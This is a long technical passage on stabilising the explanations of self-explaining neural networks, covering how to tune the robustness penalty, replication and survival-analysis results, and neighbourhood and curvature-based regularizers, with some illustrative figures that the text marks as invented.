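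The encoder can also lower the loss without improving the explanation. If one concept has the value 1 for every input, its weight acts as an offset that varies with the input, and the model can again be arbitrarily curved. Alternatively, the encoder can compute the class scores itself. A digit classifier with ten concepts could make each concept equal to the score of one class, with a weight of 1 for that class and 0 for the others. These weights never change, so the robustness loss is zero whatever the scores are, but the explanation for a seven would be that the image scored highly on "seven". Although the robustness loss itself favours this solution, the simple encoder and the requirement to reconstruct the image from its concepts make it harder to learn.

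## Setting the penalty strength and counting its cost

No formula gives the right strength λ for the robustness loss, so anyone training a model with this loss has to search for λ on their own data. If λ is too small, the loss has no effect on training. If it is too large, the model becomes nearly linear and loses the accuracy that justified using a network. Published experiments have used values from 0.000003 to 1, but these don't carry over to other projects because the size of the loss depends on the units of the inputs, the number of classes and details of the code.

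### Searching for λ

The search needs three separate sets of data. The network trains on the first, the modeller compares values of λ on the second (the validation set), and the third (the test set) stays unused until the choice is final. Because plausible values span several orders of magnitude, the grid should be logarithmic, for example 0 and the powers of ten from 0.000001 to 1. With five random starts for each of these eight values, the search takes 40 training runs. The runs at λ = 0 show how accurate and stable the model is without the penalty, so they are needed to measure any decline the penalty causes.

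For each run, the modeller records the prediction quality and a stability measure on the validation set, using the same inputs and the same search for the worst neighbour every time. The robustness loss can't serve as the stability measure because training reduces it directly, and because it can be zero at an input where the weights are changing fast. Plotting prediction quality against measured stability, with one point per run, also lets the modeller compare two projects whose values of λ aren't comparable.

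For the credit model, the averages over five runs might look like this (all numbers are invented). The last column gives the largest change in the weights within a small neighbourhood, as a share of the weight vector's length, for the applicant at the 95th percentile.

| λ | Accuracy | Log loss | Change in weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.9% | 0.412 | 85% |
| 0.0001 | 82.0% | 0.409 | 80% |
| 0.001 | 82.1% | 0.405 | 45% |
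| 0.01 | 81.8% | 0.416 | 20% |
| 0.1 | 80.7% | 0.455 | 9% |
| 1 | 78.9% | 0.540 | 2% |
| Logistic regression | 78.5% | 0.450 | 0% |

Choosing by accuracy alone gives λ = 0.001, and choosing by stability alone gives λ = 1, at which the model is hardly more accurate than logistic regression. A better rule is to decide beforehand how much accuracy the application can give up, then take the most stable setting within that limit. *Transferring Visual Explainability from Self-Explaining to Prediction-Only Vision Transformers via Task Arithmetic* (2025) describes a rule of this kind for a different coefficient, with a tolerance of 0.5 percentage points. The researchers settled on the rule and the tolerance after seeing earlier results, so their results illustrate the rule without testing it. The same tolerance gives λ = 0.01 for the credit model.

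The tolerance should not be smaller than the noise. With 1,000 applicants in the validation set, an accuracy of 82% has a standard error of about 1.2 points. Comparisons between two models on the same applicants are more precise, because the models make many of the same mistakes, but a tolerance of 0.1 points would still be too small to be meaningful. The choice should also rest on the average over the random starts, because the best single run may just have been lucky.

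Some evidence from related methods suggests that accuracy alone is a poor guide to setting the penalty strength. *Hide&Seek* (2026) compares methods that select a few important features for each input, with λ controlling how many. For one of them, INVASE, choosing the λ that gave the best predictions would have made the method worse at identifying the features that mattered.

The grid may also need refining. *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability* (2026) varied the strength of a stability penalty in concept bottleneck models, which first predict a set of human-labelled concepts and then use them to predict the class. Resistance to attacks on the concepts jumped at one penalty strength. A SENN may behave differently, but it takes little extra compute to add a few values of λ wherever the stability measure changes most between neighbouring grid points.

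### Signs of too little and too much

With too little regularization, the stability measure stays at its λ = 0 value. The weights still differ from the model's gradient on the validation inputs, and runs with different random starts make similar predictions with different weights. If the robustness loss is close to zero on the training inputs but much higher on the validation inputs, raising λ may not help, because there is little loss left to reduce on the training inputs. Computing the loss at additional points between training inputs is more likely to help.

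If the penalty is too strong, accuracy falls towards that of a linear model, and each weight has nearly the same value for every input. The standard deviation of each weight across the validation set measures how much it varies. If all these standard deviations are close to zero, logistic regression would do the same job with much less effort.

A strong penalty can worsen the log loss, which is high when the correct class gets a low probability, before it lowers accuracy. As the previous section showed, a strong penalty tends to shrink the scores. Shrinking them all by the same factor doesn't change which class ranks first, so accuracy stays the same, but the probabilities can become much less informative. In a two-class model, for example, halving a score from 2 to 1 lowers the probability from 0.88 to 0.73.

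Shrinking also makes the explanations look more stable than they are. Halving all the weights halves every change in them, but the explanations remain just as erratic in relative terms. Dividing the change by the length of the weights, as in the table above, removes this effect. Alabdallah and colleagues instead measure the angle between two explanations, because the scale of the output has no meaning in their survival models. Shrinking does not affect the angle, but the angle also fails to detect when all the weights double between two neighbouring inputs.

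If the concepts are learned, they need to be checked again whenever λ is raised. A higher λ pushes the encoder further toward computing the class scores itself, and the model would then score well on stability even though its explanations are uninformative.

### The original results

On MNIST, the penalty seemed to reduce accuracy very little. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola report a test accuracy of 99.11% at λ = 0 and 98.7% at λ = 1, the strongest setting they tried, with all other settings in between. The model behind their published digit explanations reached 99.03%. Errors on the 10,000 test images rose by nearly half, from 89 at λ = 0 to about 130 at λ = 1, which is still a small number for most purposes.

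Their other headline results are less informative about the penalty. On COMPAS, SENN reached 82.02% accuracy, compared with 78.54% for logistic regression. On CIFAR-10, it reached 78.56%. Both SENN results used "default parameters", without a stated λ or a matching result at λ = 0. The COMPAS comparison therefore measures the accuracy gained by letting the weights vary, not the accuracy lost by keeping them stable. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola describe the CIFAR-10 result as on par with regularized models of the same size, though the best image classifiers of the time were already well above 95%.

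They varied λ on COMPAS and on a breast cancer dataset, and plotted stability and accuracy together. Overall, stronger penalties gave more stable weights and lower accuracy. But they report, with some surprise, that the penalty often improved accuracy, and they suggest it acted as extra regularization, keeping the network from fitting noise in the training data.

That is plausible for small datasets, where overfitting is a danger. Chance is another possible explanation, since the paper reports no repeated runs or error bars. Its breast cancer data came from the UCI repository, where each breast cancer dataset has fewer than 700 cases. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola set aside 10% of each UCI dataset for testing, so a single patient shifts the accuracy by more than 1.4 percentage points. For COMPAS, a test set of 600 people would give a standard error of about 1.6 points. On MNIST, which is much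 larger, no model with the penalty beat the one without it. This fits both explanations, because a larger dataset reduces both overfitting and noise.

### The Amsterdam replication

In 2020 four graduate students in Amsterdam, Omar Elbaghdadi, Aman Hussain, Chris Hoenes and Ivan Bardarov, rebuilt SENN from the description in the paper. They released their version as a software package, which Hussain, Hoenes and colleagues (2020) document in *Welcome to SENN's documentation!* Their blog post about the project, *Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, reports test accuracies on MNIST and COMPAS similar to the original ones.

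The students agree that a stronger penalty (a larger λ) lowers accuracy, but they found a significantly larger drop than the 2018 paper did. The post gives no figures for either result. The students also struggled to find examples whose explanations made sense, and the ones they found were not typical of the model's output.

The two groups agree on overall accuracy but disagree on what happens as λ grows. This suggests that the difference comes from the robustness loss more than from the data or the basic architecture. One possible cause is the bug that the students believe they found in a public implementation. If it weakened the loss, the original accuracy would barely have fallen even at λ = 1. But the post does not describe the bug, and it notes that the code was not officially released with the paper. It is unknown whether the bug affected any published result.

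A more ordinary explanation is that λ = 1 set different penalty strengths in the two programs. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola standardized the pixels. On a scale from 0 to 1, MNIST pixels have a standard deviation of about 0.31, so skipping this step makes the robustness loss 3.2 times larger for the same function. Summing the robustness loss over a batch of 64 images, while still averaging the prediction error, would make the robustness loss 64 times larger. Either difference shifts the whole accuracy curve along the λ axis, changing the drop in accuracy at any given λ.

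Plotting accuracy against measured stability for both programs would help decide between these explanations. If the curves coincide, the programs only scale λ differently. If the students' version loses more accuracy for the same stability, something else is the cause, perhaps the training settings or chance differences between runs. The students thought it too harsh to call the original results invalid and recommended more experiments.

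Comparisons of COMPAS accuracies also depend on how each group prepared the data. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola removed people whose label differed from that of at least 80% of otherwise identical cases, which makes the task easier for any model.

The complaint about explanations has less to do with λ. The students put much of the blame on the concepts and on describing each one by a few example images. A stable weight is useless if nobody can identify the concept it applies to. In *Exploring Siamese Networks for Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, Edward Günther, Massimo Höhn and Carina Schnuck also tried to improve the concepts. They trained SENN and two versions with redesigned encoders on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with λ between 0.0001 and 1. The accuracies were too similar to choose between the designs, so they compared the concepts instead. In an earlier post, *Self-Explaining Neural Networks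 Revisited*, they had concluded that SENN alone would most likely not be enough, mainly because its concepts are not independent enough of each other.

### Survival analysis

Alabdallah and colleagues provide the most extensive accuracy results for SENN since 2018. They used the C-index to compare their model, CoxSE, with the classical linear Cox model and with DeepSurv, an ordinary neural network for survival data. The C-index is the percentage of comparable pairs of patients in which the model assigns the higher risk to the one who has the event first. Random guessing gives a C-index of 50.

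| Dataset | Patients | Linear Cox | DeepSurv | CoxSE | Chosen strength for CoxSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, linear | 50,000 | 67.67 | 67.68 | 67.68 | 0.5 |
| Simulated, quadratic | 50,000 | 50.07 | 75.30 | 75.29 | 0.000003 |
| Simulated, with interaction | 50,000 | 50.01 | 77.92 | 77.93 | 0.00001 |
| FLCHAIN (blood test study) | 7,874 | 78.33 | 78.45 | 78.57 | 0.00004 |
| SEER (cancer registry) | 458,117 | 80.05 | 84.35 | 84.37 | 0.00001 |

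CoxSE matches the ordinary network everywhere, and on the SEER data it beats the linear model by more than four points. In the journal version of their paper, published in January 2026, Alabdallah and colleagues again conclude that SENN keeps the predictive power of the black-box model.

The last column weakens this as evidence that stability doesn't reduce accuracy. At a strength of 0.00001, a gap of 1 between the weights and the gradient adds only 0.00001 to the training objective. Unless the code scales the loss unusually, the penalty can hardly have influenced training on any dataset except the linear one, where it doesn't reduce accuracy. Cross-validation tends to choose such small values if it is based only on predictions, as it probably was here. The results therefore show that computing fresh weights for every patient need not reduce accuracy, but not how making those weights stable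 would affect it.

Alabdallah and colleagues found that CoxSE's explanations were more stable than SHAP explanations of DeepSurv, and they credit the penalty. With penalty strengths this low, other causes seem more likely. For the SEER data, cross-validation chose a network with one hidden layer of four units, which limits how erratically the weights can vary. SHAP also measures contributions, which vary with the input even when a model is linear. Comparing CoxSE with and without the penalty would settle the question, but they do not report that comparison.

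The C-index also can't detect shrinking, because it depends only on the order of the risks. Halving every patient's log-risk would leave it unchanged, even though the predicted differences between patients would then be too small.

### A controller for mobile networks

Nowosadko, Ruggeri and Terra (2025), in *Self-Explaining Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Network Resource Allocation*, used SENN for a controller that decides which base stations a phone connects to. The network learned by trial and error (reinforcement learning), and its reward was the quality of the users' connections. The simulation had three phones and three base stations. With λ = 0.001, SENN's average return per episode was 1.805, compared with 1.803 for an ordinary network and 1.428 for the best hand-written rule. A SENN with an added constant offset averaged 1.780.

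Nowosadko and colleagues nevertheless describe the ordinary network as the best, and attribute SENN's small deficit to the robustness loss. The deficit appears only in the medians, which were 1.807 for SENN and 1.890 for the ordinary network. Returns varied by 0.2 or more between episodes and there were only 15 episodes, so a difference of this size could easily be chance, and the penalty did not clearly lower returns at this λ.

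They also trained one model for each of several values of λ and tested each on 3,600 time steps, equivalent to three episodes. They report a trade-off between stability and performance, but describe it as returns falling when either λ or the Lipschitz constant rises. If both statements hold, a stronger penalty made the model less stable, which is the opposite of its purpose. Part of the problem may be their formula, which measures the change in the model's output, whereas the 2018 measure uses the change in the weights. A linear controller with large coefficients would score badly on their formula, although its explanations never change.

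Reinforcement learning complicates any such sweep, because controllers trained with different values of λ make different decisions and so encounter different situations. Nowosadko and colleagues estimated each model's Lipschitz constant on the situations from its own evaluation, so part of the difference between the models' estimates may come from the inputs. Testing all the models on the same set of situations would avoid this.

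When the researchers clustered explanations of the same decision, stronger penalties (higher λ) did produce more clearly separated clusters, based on five models. This makes the controller's typical reasons easier to summarize, but explanations can still jump sharply from one cluster to another. Nowosadko and colleagues name sensitivity to λ as the main limitation of their approach and say that no single value works for every problem.

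### The size of the tests

All these experiments are small. The parametrizer for COMPAS and the UCI datasets has hidden layers of 10, 5 and 5 units. The one for the SEER data has about 300 parameters, although it was trained on data from hundreds of thousands of patients. The mobile-network controller has 13 inputs and roughly 150,000 parameters, while current language models have billions. The largest inputs in any of the tests are CIFAR-10 photographs of 32 by 32 pixels. The Amsterdam students argued that their own good accuracy on MNIST and COMPAS can't show that SENN keeps up with state-of-the-art models.

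The penalty could well reduce accuracy more on harder tasks. If the true function curves sharply, a model that must stay close to linear around each input will fit it less well. Any gain from reduced overfitting would probably shrink as the dataset grows. Using 40 training runs to choose the penalty strength is easy for a network with 300 parameters but out of the question for one that takes weeks to train.

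## Penalties that cover a neighbourhood

The robustness loss uses derivatives at single points, so it can be zero at every training input while the weights vary widely between those inputs. Penalties that compare each input with nearby points partly address this. They can compare the weights at two points directly, or measure how far the model departs from a linear function across a neighbourhood.

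### Comparing the weights themselves

The most direct penalty takes two neighbouring inputs x and x′ and adds ‖θ(x) − θ(x′)‖² to the training objective. In a time series every point has an obvious neighbour, the next time step. Marcinkevičs and Vogt used this in their 2021 model for Granger causality. One variable Granger-causes another if the second variable's future depends on the first one's past. Their model, generalised vector autoregression, forecasts p variables from their last K values:

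x_t = Ψ₁(x_{t−1}) x_{t−1} + … + Ψ_K(x_{t−K}) x_{t−K} + noise

Each Ψ is a neural network that returns a p × p table of weights. The entry in row i and column j is the weight of variable j in the forecast for variable i. Training minimises

mean squared forecast error + λ · (size of the weights) + γ · (mean of ‖Ψ_{t+1} − Ψ_t‖²)

where Ψ_t stands for all the weights used at time t. The λ term shrinks the weights of links that don't exist. The γ term replaces SENN's robustness loss, and if it is zero, the model behaves like an ordinary linear one on the training series. Because the differences are squared, a weight that rises from 0 to 1 in one step costs 1, while the same rise spread over ten steps costs only 0.1. The penalty therefore tolerates slow drift much better than jumps.

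The penalty requires almost no extra computation, since the model already needs these weights for its forecasts and the penalty uses no derivatives with respect to the input. Memory is a bigger concern, because with 20 variables and 5 past values the networks output 2,000 weights per time step. Training and inference on data of this size took 198 seconds on modest hardware, compared with 50 to 2,024 seconds for four other neural methods.

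Marcinkevičs and Vogt tested whether the weights identify the right links. On a simulated system with 20 variables, their balanced accuracy (the average of the share of true links found and the share of absent links rejected) was 0.982, compared with 0.838 for a linear model. On a harder version of the system, the scores were 0.885 and 0.585. In simulated populations of predators and prey, the weights also identified the signs of effects, with balanced accuracies of 0.932 for positive effects and 0.999 for negative ones. Moderate smoothing improved the recovery of links on the harder system, though the λ term mattered more. On simulated brain scans with only 200 time points, both terms helped considerably. But the researchers chose the penalty strengths that gave the best match with the true links, which are unknown in real applications. The tests also measured how well the weights recover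 links, not how steady the weights are.

The penalty also does not account for how far the input moved. If the series jumps to a very different state, the penalty still pushes the weights to stay similar, and it never compares two nearly identical inputs recorded months apart. Dividing by the squared distance between the inputs would fix the first problem.

For data without a time order, x′ can be a slightly altered copy of x or another case from the dataset. In the sine example from the second section, the robustness loss is zero at (1, 1), but the squared difference between the weights at that point and at (1.0157, 1) is 8.1. Comparing the weights directly also works for variables coded as 0 or 1.

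A difference penalty alone does not tie the weights to the model's behaviour. For example, the weights 1 + 0.01 sin(100x₂)/x₁ on x₁ and 0 on x₂ reproduce the rippled function x₁ + 0.01 sin(100x₂). Near x₁ = 1 the first weight varies by at most about 0.02, so the penalty is tiny, although the true slope in x₂ swings between 1 and −1. This explanation may satisfy users interested in larger changes in x₂, which have very little effect, but it is wrong for those who need to know what a small change would do. A difference penalty is the natural choice for time series and for comparisons between specific pairs of people, and it works best alongside a term that keeps the weights faithful to the model.

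### The error of a linear approximation

The other penalties rest on a different measurement. Take the function

f(x) = x + 0.1 sin(10x)

at x = 0. Its slope there is 2, so the first-order Taylor approximation, which is the tangent, is 2x. At x = 0.1 the function is 0.184 and the tangent 0.2, an error of 0.016. At x = 0.5 the function is 0.404 and the tangent 1, an error of 0.596. Instead of the tangent, we could also fit a line to the function's values over the whole interval by least squares.

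| Interval around 0 | Largest error of the tangent | Slope of the fitted line | Largest error of the fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.01 | 0.00002 | 2.00 | 0.00001 |
| ±0.1 | 0.016 | 1.90 | 0.006 |
| ±0.5 | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.11 |
| ±2 | 1.91 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Within 0.01 of x = 0, the function is practically linear, so a penalty on that interval would have almost no effect on the ripple. Within 0.5, the tangent's error exceeds the function's own value at the end of the interval, and training can reduce the error only by flattening the ripple. The fitted slope falls from 2 to about 1 as the interval grows, so the estimate of how strongly x affects the prediction depends on the distance. The second derivative at x = 0 is zero, so measuring the curvature only at that point would not detect the ripple.

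### Searching for the largest error

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, turned the tangent's error into a training penalty called local linearity regularization. Their aim was to protect image classifiers against small changes to an image that alter the predicted class. They applied the penalty to ℓ(x), the prediction error at x, and measured its departure from linearity after a change δ:

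g(δ) = |ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δᵀ∇ℓ(x)|

Let δ* be the change with the largest g in the neighbourhood. The training objective is

ℓ(x) + λ g(δ*) + μ |δ*ᵀ∇ℓ(x)|

Both penalty terms come from a simple bound. For any δ in the neighbourhood, ℓ changes by no more than |δᵀ∇ℓ(x)|, which the tangent predicts, plus g(δ*), the most by which the tangent can be wrong. Finding δ* takes a search at every training step:

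```
δ = random point in the neighbourhood
repeat M times:
    move δ a little in the direction that raises g(δ)
    if δ has left the neighbourhood, move it back to the edge
hold δ fixed and update the network to lower
    ℓ(x) + λ · g(δ) + μ · |δ · gradient of ℓ at x|
```

The search has to start at a random point because g and its slope are both zero at δ = 0, which gives no direction to follow. Each repetition requires one more gradient computation, and the final update requires differentiating twice, as with the robustness loss. Qin and colleagues replaced ReLU with softplus because the method requires a smooth function.

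In the ImageNet tests, the attacker could change each pixel value by up to 4 on the 0 to 255 scale. A 152-layer network trained with the penalty classified 47.0% of the attacked images correctly, compared with 39.7% after adversarial training, which trains directly on attacked images. On unaltered images, accuracy was 72.7% with the penalty and 69.2% with adversarial training. Training with the penalty took 7 hours on 128 processor cores, compared with 36 hours for adversarial training on the same cores, because two search steps were enough for the penalty and adversarial training used 30.

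A short search suffices because, on a nearly linear surface, a single gradient already points towards the worst change. On CIFAR-10, penalising g alone with two steps gave 44.5% accuracy under the strongest attack, though one step was too few and left only 1.6%. Adversarial training with one or two steps produced networks whose error surface was so jagged that the short search found no harmful change, and a stronger attack reduced their accuracy to zero.

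All these figures measure predictions under attack. They show that the penalty makes the error surface more linear, which should stabilise its gradients, but Qin and colleagues did not set out to measure explanations.

### A version for relevance weights

Three changes adapt this penalty to a model with built-in weights. It should apply to the score instead of the prediction error, because the prediction error is curved even for a linear classifier. With two classes and the usual log loss, moving the score of the correct class from 0 to 1 lowers the loss from 0.693 to 0.313, while the tangent predicts 0.193. The original penalty would charge a linear model for that error of 0.12, although its explanations never change. The μ term should go for a similar reason, since large slopes are no fault if they are steady. And the line should have the slopes θ(x) that the user sees, in place of the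 gradient. The error is then

|f(x + δ) − f(x) − θ(x)ᵀδ|

When the concepts are the raw features and there is no offset, f(x + δ) is θ(x + δ)ᵀ(x + δ), and the error simplifies to

|(θ(x + δ) − θ(x))ᵀ(x + δ)|

This takes only two evaluations of the network and no second differentiation.

The simplified form also shows that a single comparison can miss a change in the weights, if the change is perpendicular to x + δ. Over a whole neighbourhood that escape closes. Suppose the linear explanation at x is never off by more than E within distance r of x, and the one at x′ never by more than E′ within r of x′. If d is the distance between the two inputs, both explanations are accurate on a ball of radius r − d/2 around their midpoint, so on that ball they differ by at most E + E′. Two linear functions that stay so close must have similar slopes:

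‖θ(x) − θ(x′)‖ ≤ (E + E′) / (r − d/2)

In the sine example with r = 0.1, the explanation at (1, 1) has no error, and the one at (1.0157, 1) is off by up to 0.285. The bound on the difference between their weights is 3.1, and the actual difference is 2.85. A small worst-case error at two nearby inputs therefore guarantees that their weights are similar, while a small robustness loss at both does not. In practice, E is estimated by a search, so the guarantee can fail if the search misses the largest error.

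*Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks* (June 2026) proposes a penalty of this kind, called local fidelity regularization. It is for the tabular design in which the network computes an offset along with the weights. Ideally the weights would match the model's gradient, but computing those derivatives is expensive and unstable. Instead, the linear model at x has to predict the network's output at a nearby artificial point,

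x̃ = x + α(x′ − x)

where x′ is another training case with the same class or a similar target value, and α is a fraction between 0 and 1. Interpolation is useful because cases in a table with many columns tend to lie far apart, and even the nearest real neighbour may be too distant for a linear function to reach. For someone training a SENN-style model on tabular data today, this is the simplest neighbourhood penalty to start with.

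### Enlarging the linear regions of a ReLU network

The gradient of a ReLU network changes only at the borders between its linear regions. Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019), in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, train the network to keep those borders away from the data. Let zⱼ(x) be the input to the j-th ReLU unit. The unit switches where zⱼ is zero, and because zⱼ is itself linear within the region, the distance from x to that border is |zⱼ(x)| / ‖∇zⱼ(x)‖. The margin is the smallest of these distances over all units:

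margin(x) = min over j of |zⱼ(x)| / ‖∇zⱼ(x)‖

The gradient provably stays the same within this distance of x. The function max(x₁, x₂) from the second section can be computed with a ReLU unit whose input is x₁ − x₂. At (1.001, 1), that input is 0.001 and its gradient has length 1.41, so the margin is at most 0.0007.

Maximising the margin directly works badly, since only the nearest unit affects it and the ratio is awkward to optimise. Lee and colleagues get round this by noting that doubling everything that enters a unit and halving everything that leaves it does not change the network's function. They can therefore ask for |zⱼ| to be at least 1 at every training input, which makes the margin at least 1 divided by the largest ‖∇zⱼ‖. What remains is to keep the gradients small. The penalty for each unit is

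‖∇zⱼ(x)‖² + C · max(0, 1 − |zⱼ(x)|)

and training averages it over all units, or over those with the highest values.

Computing the penalty requires the gradient of every hidden unit. On a small MNIST network, an ordinary training step took 1.3 milliseconds, and a step with the penalty took 312 milliseconds when the gradients were computed by standard backward passes. Lee and colleagues held the on–off pattern of the units fixed, which makes the network linear, and computed all the gradients from forward passes with one input switched on at a time. This reduced the step to 27 milliseconds, and using three randomly chosen inputs instead of all 784 reduced it to 3 milliseconds.

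The median margin on MNIST test images rose from 0.0006 to 0.0092 with accuracy unchanged at 98%. A stronger setting raised it to 0.0297, but lowered accuracy to 97% and put some ones and sevens in the same linear region. The relative gains are large, but the starting margin was very small. If pixels run from 0 to 1, a margin of 0.0092 covers a change of one grey level in each of at most five pixels.

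Under larger changes to the input, stability depends on how much the gradient differs between regions. Lee and colleagues tested the penalty on photographs from Caltech-256, which has 256 kinds of object, letting each pixel value change by up to 8 out of 256. Accuracy rose from 80.7% to 80.8%. For the median image, the penalty lowered both the average change in the gradient and the largest change they found by about 6%. For the least stable image, the largest change fell by 29%. These improvements in stability are far smaller than expected from the margins on digits.

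The method suits ordinary ReLU networks explained by their gradients, when a proof of stability within a tiny radius is useful. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018) describes a related penalty for proving that the predicted class cannot change, so it pushes away the decision boundary as well as the region's borders. The guarantee is weaker for a SENN, because the weights inside a region of a ReLU parametrizer change at a constant rate instead of staying constant. The squared-gradient term still helps, because smaller slopes in the hidden units usually mean slower changes in θ(x).

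### Fitting a simple model to sampled neighbours

A tangent uses only the slope at x, so a ripple can throw it off. Plumb, Perer and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability*, penalise the error of a fitted linear model instead. At each training input, their method

1. draws m random neighbours x′₁ to x′ₘ,
2. computes the network's prediction for each,
3. fits a linear model β to those predictions by least squares, and
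4. adds the mean squared error of the fit, (1/m) Σ (f(x′ⱼ) − βᵀx′ⱼ)², to the training objective.

Training differentiates through the fit, so the network learns to be easy to approximate. The design is meant for any differentiable model that a user will later explain with a method such as LIME.

With d features, the fit takes on the order of d³ + d²m operations, and m has to exceed d, since a linear model can match d points exactly and the penalty would be zero. This is manageable for a table with 90 columns, but a 784-pixel digit requires nearly a billion operations and more than 784 extra predictions per image. Plumb and colleagues offer a faster version that varies one randomly chosen feature at a time, but it misses interactions between features. For example, it never penalises the function x₁x₂, which is linear in each feature when the other is held fixed, even though the slope in x₁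 depends entirely on x₂.

Their largest test used 515,345 songs with 90 features each to predict the year of release. The full penalty lowered the prediction error from 0.583 to 0.557. The error of LIME's explanations around each song fell from 0.117 to 0.029, and the explanations' average squared change between neighbours fell from 0.037 to 0.0017. On six smaller regression datasets, predictions stayed about as accurate or improved, and the explanations' error typically fell by a quarter or more. Ordinary L1 and L2 penalties on the network's parameters barely affected the explanations.

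They also ran a test with people, which is rare in this literature. Participants had to raise a model's predicted house price to a target by changing one unnamed feature at a time, guided by LIME's explanations. The 54 participants in the final analysis needed 8.0 steps on average with the penalised model and 11.5 with a normally trained one. When asked which explanations were more useful, 28 chose the penalised model's, 11 chose the normally trained model's, and 15 had no preference.

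Plumb and colleagues found SENN clearly less accurate than their own method on a small breast cancer dataset. When they raised their penalty until the two networks were about equally accurate, LIME explained their network better than it explained SENN. SENN's own weights predicted its output at nearby inputs with an error of 0.00003, far below the 0.0035 for LIME's explanations of the penalised network. The weights were less stable than those explanations, but the two may be on different scales, because LIME explained probabilities.

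The image experiments used a simpler penalty, the mean of (f(x′) − f(x))². It lowered the instability of gradient maps on MNIST from 6.94 to 0.0008 while accuracy stayed at 99%. This drop overstates the improvement, because the penalty penalizes any change in the output and so shrinks the gradient itself.

Lee, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Functional Transparency for Structured Data*, allow any kind of simple model. They describe training as a cooperative game between the network and a "witness", such as a linear model or a small decision tree, fitted afresh around each input. The symmetric version penalises the network for disagreement with the witness at any point in the neighbourhood. The asymmetric version still fits the witness to the whole neighbourhood, but penalises the network only for disagreement at the central point. This version is easier to program and trained faster in their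 tests, at 20.6 sequences per second compared with 14.6.

Their experiment on vibrations in machine bearings shows the downside of stability unusually clearly. The network forecast 20 time steps from the previous 80, and the witnesses were linear. The last column measures how much a witness's coefficients changed from one time step to the next.

| Penalty (asymmetric version) | Forecast error (× 100) | Change in coefficients (× 100) |
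|---|---|---|
| None | 8.14 | 7.34 |
| Weakest | 8.06 | 7.20 |
| Second | 8.31 | 5.71 |
| Third | 9.28 | 1.18 |
| Fourth | 9.79 | 0.14 |
| Strongest | 9.83 | 0.00 |

The weakest penalty lowered the forecast error slightly. Cutting the change in coefficients by 22% raised the error by 2%, and cutting it by 84% raised the error by 14%. Lee and colleagues also predicted the toxicity of 7,831 molecules, with decision trees as witnesses. The symmetric penalty improved agreement between the network and the trees and slightly improved the predictions. Requiring every neighbourhood to stay within a fixed tolerance made the predictions much worse, because a few molecules behave unlike their neighbours. Witnesses are the best option when the inputs are graphs or sequences and a weight per raw feature would mean little.

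### Random samples or a worst-case search

Sampling random neighbours takes little computation and works well in one dimension. For x + 0.1 sin(10x) on the interval ±0.5, the tangent at 0 has an average error of 0.24, not far below the maximum of 0.60. With many features, the average error can be much smaller than the maximum. Suppose a model with 784 input pixels curves in only one direction. A step of length r along that direction gives an error of cr²/2, where c is the curvature. A random step of the same length has, on average, only 1/784 of its squared length in that direction, so the average error is 784 times smaller. Training on random neighbours can therefore leave the curvature in that direction almost unchanged.

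The Caltech-256 experiment seems to contradict this, since the largest gradient change Lee and colleagues found for the median image was only 1.4 times the average over random neighbours. But the gradient of a ReLU network gives no usable direction for this search, so they used a genetic algorithm, which tries out and recombines candidate images. With about 268,000 input values per image, the largest change it found was probably well below the true maximum.

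A network can learn to defeat the particular search used in training instead of becoming more linear, as the jagged networks in the CIFAR-10 experiment show. A check after training should therefore use a much stronger search. Qin and colleagues trained with one or two search steps, then measured the tangent's error with 50.

Random neighbours are the better choice for ordinary noise in the data, such as rounding or small measurement errors, because they resemble the changes that noise causes. If someone could choose inputs to distort an explanation, only a search for neighbours with large errors protects against this. The two methods can easily be combined by drawing a handful of random neighbours and taking a few search steps from the one with the largest error.

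### Choosing the neighbourhood

What the penalty enforces depends on the size of the neighbourhood. Every smooth model has a small penalty when the radius is tiny, but only a nearly linear model does when the radius spans the data. For a smooth function, the tangent's error usually shrinks with the square of the radius, so halving the radius cuts the effect of the same λ to about a quarter. Changing the radius therefore means tuning λ again. Plumb and colleagues reduced this problem by setting the penalty's strength to between 0.1% and 10% of the prediction error at the start of training.

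They standardized all features and drew neighbours with a standard deviation of 0.5 per feature for training and 0.1 for evaluation. If the features are independent, a training neighbour is about a third as far from the original case as a randomly chosen case is, and an evaluation neighbour about 7% as far, regardless of the number of features. They call 0.5 very large, but on the housing data, training with it generally gave the best explanations even in the smaller evaluation neighbourhoods. So a reasonable starting point is a training radius somewhat larger than the one over which the explanations have to be stable.

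Too large a radius lowers accuracy. When Qin and colleagues trained on ImageNet for changes of up to 16 grey levels instead of 4, accuracy on unaltered images was 51.2% instead of 72.7%, and robustness was no better than with adversarial training. They suspect that changes of this size are no longer small, since the altered images contained visible parts of other objects. They increased the radius gradually from zero, which lets the network learn the task before the constraint becomes strict. For the 16-level model, they report increasing the radius over 90 epochs (passes through the data) but training for only 55, so the model may never have reached the full radius.

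The shape of the neighbourhood matters as much as its size. Adding independent noise to every feature produces applicants with 2.03 missed payments, so the penalty acts partly on inputs that cannot occur. Interpolating between real cases, as local fidelity regularization does, stays closer to the data but has two drawbacks. First, if every file lists both a monthly and a yearly salary, every interpolated file keeps the same ratio between them, so the penalty cannot determine how to split the weight between the two, whereas independent noise would. Second, the interpolation is between cases of the same class, so the penalty rarely tests the space between accepted and rejected applicants, where people are most likely to ask for an explanation.

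Using only real neighbours avoids artificial inputs, but each point must have enough neighbours. Lee and colleagues prove that a neighbourhood must contain at least d + 1 points before a linear witness with d coefficients can fail to fit it, and at least 2ᵏ + 1 for a decision tree of depth k. In their toxicity data, about 40% of the molecules had neighbourhoods of at most two molecules, which even the smallest tree fits perfectly. The penalty had no effect around those molecules, and this would not be visible from its average value.

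## Reducing curvature, directly and indirectly

Penalizing the error of a linear approximation lowers a model's curvature as a by-product. The methods in this section target curvature itself or some part of training that affects it. They suit explanations that equal the model's gradient and built-in weights that training has matched to the gradient, because both can change only as fast as the gradient does.

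### The curvature bound

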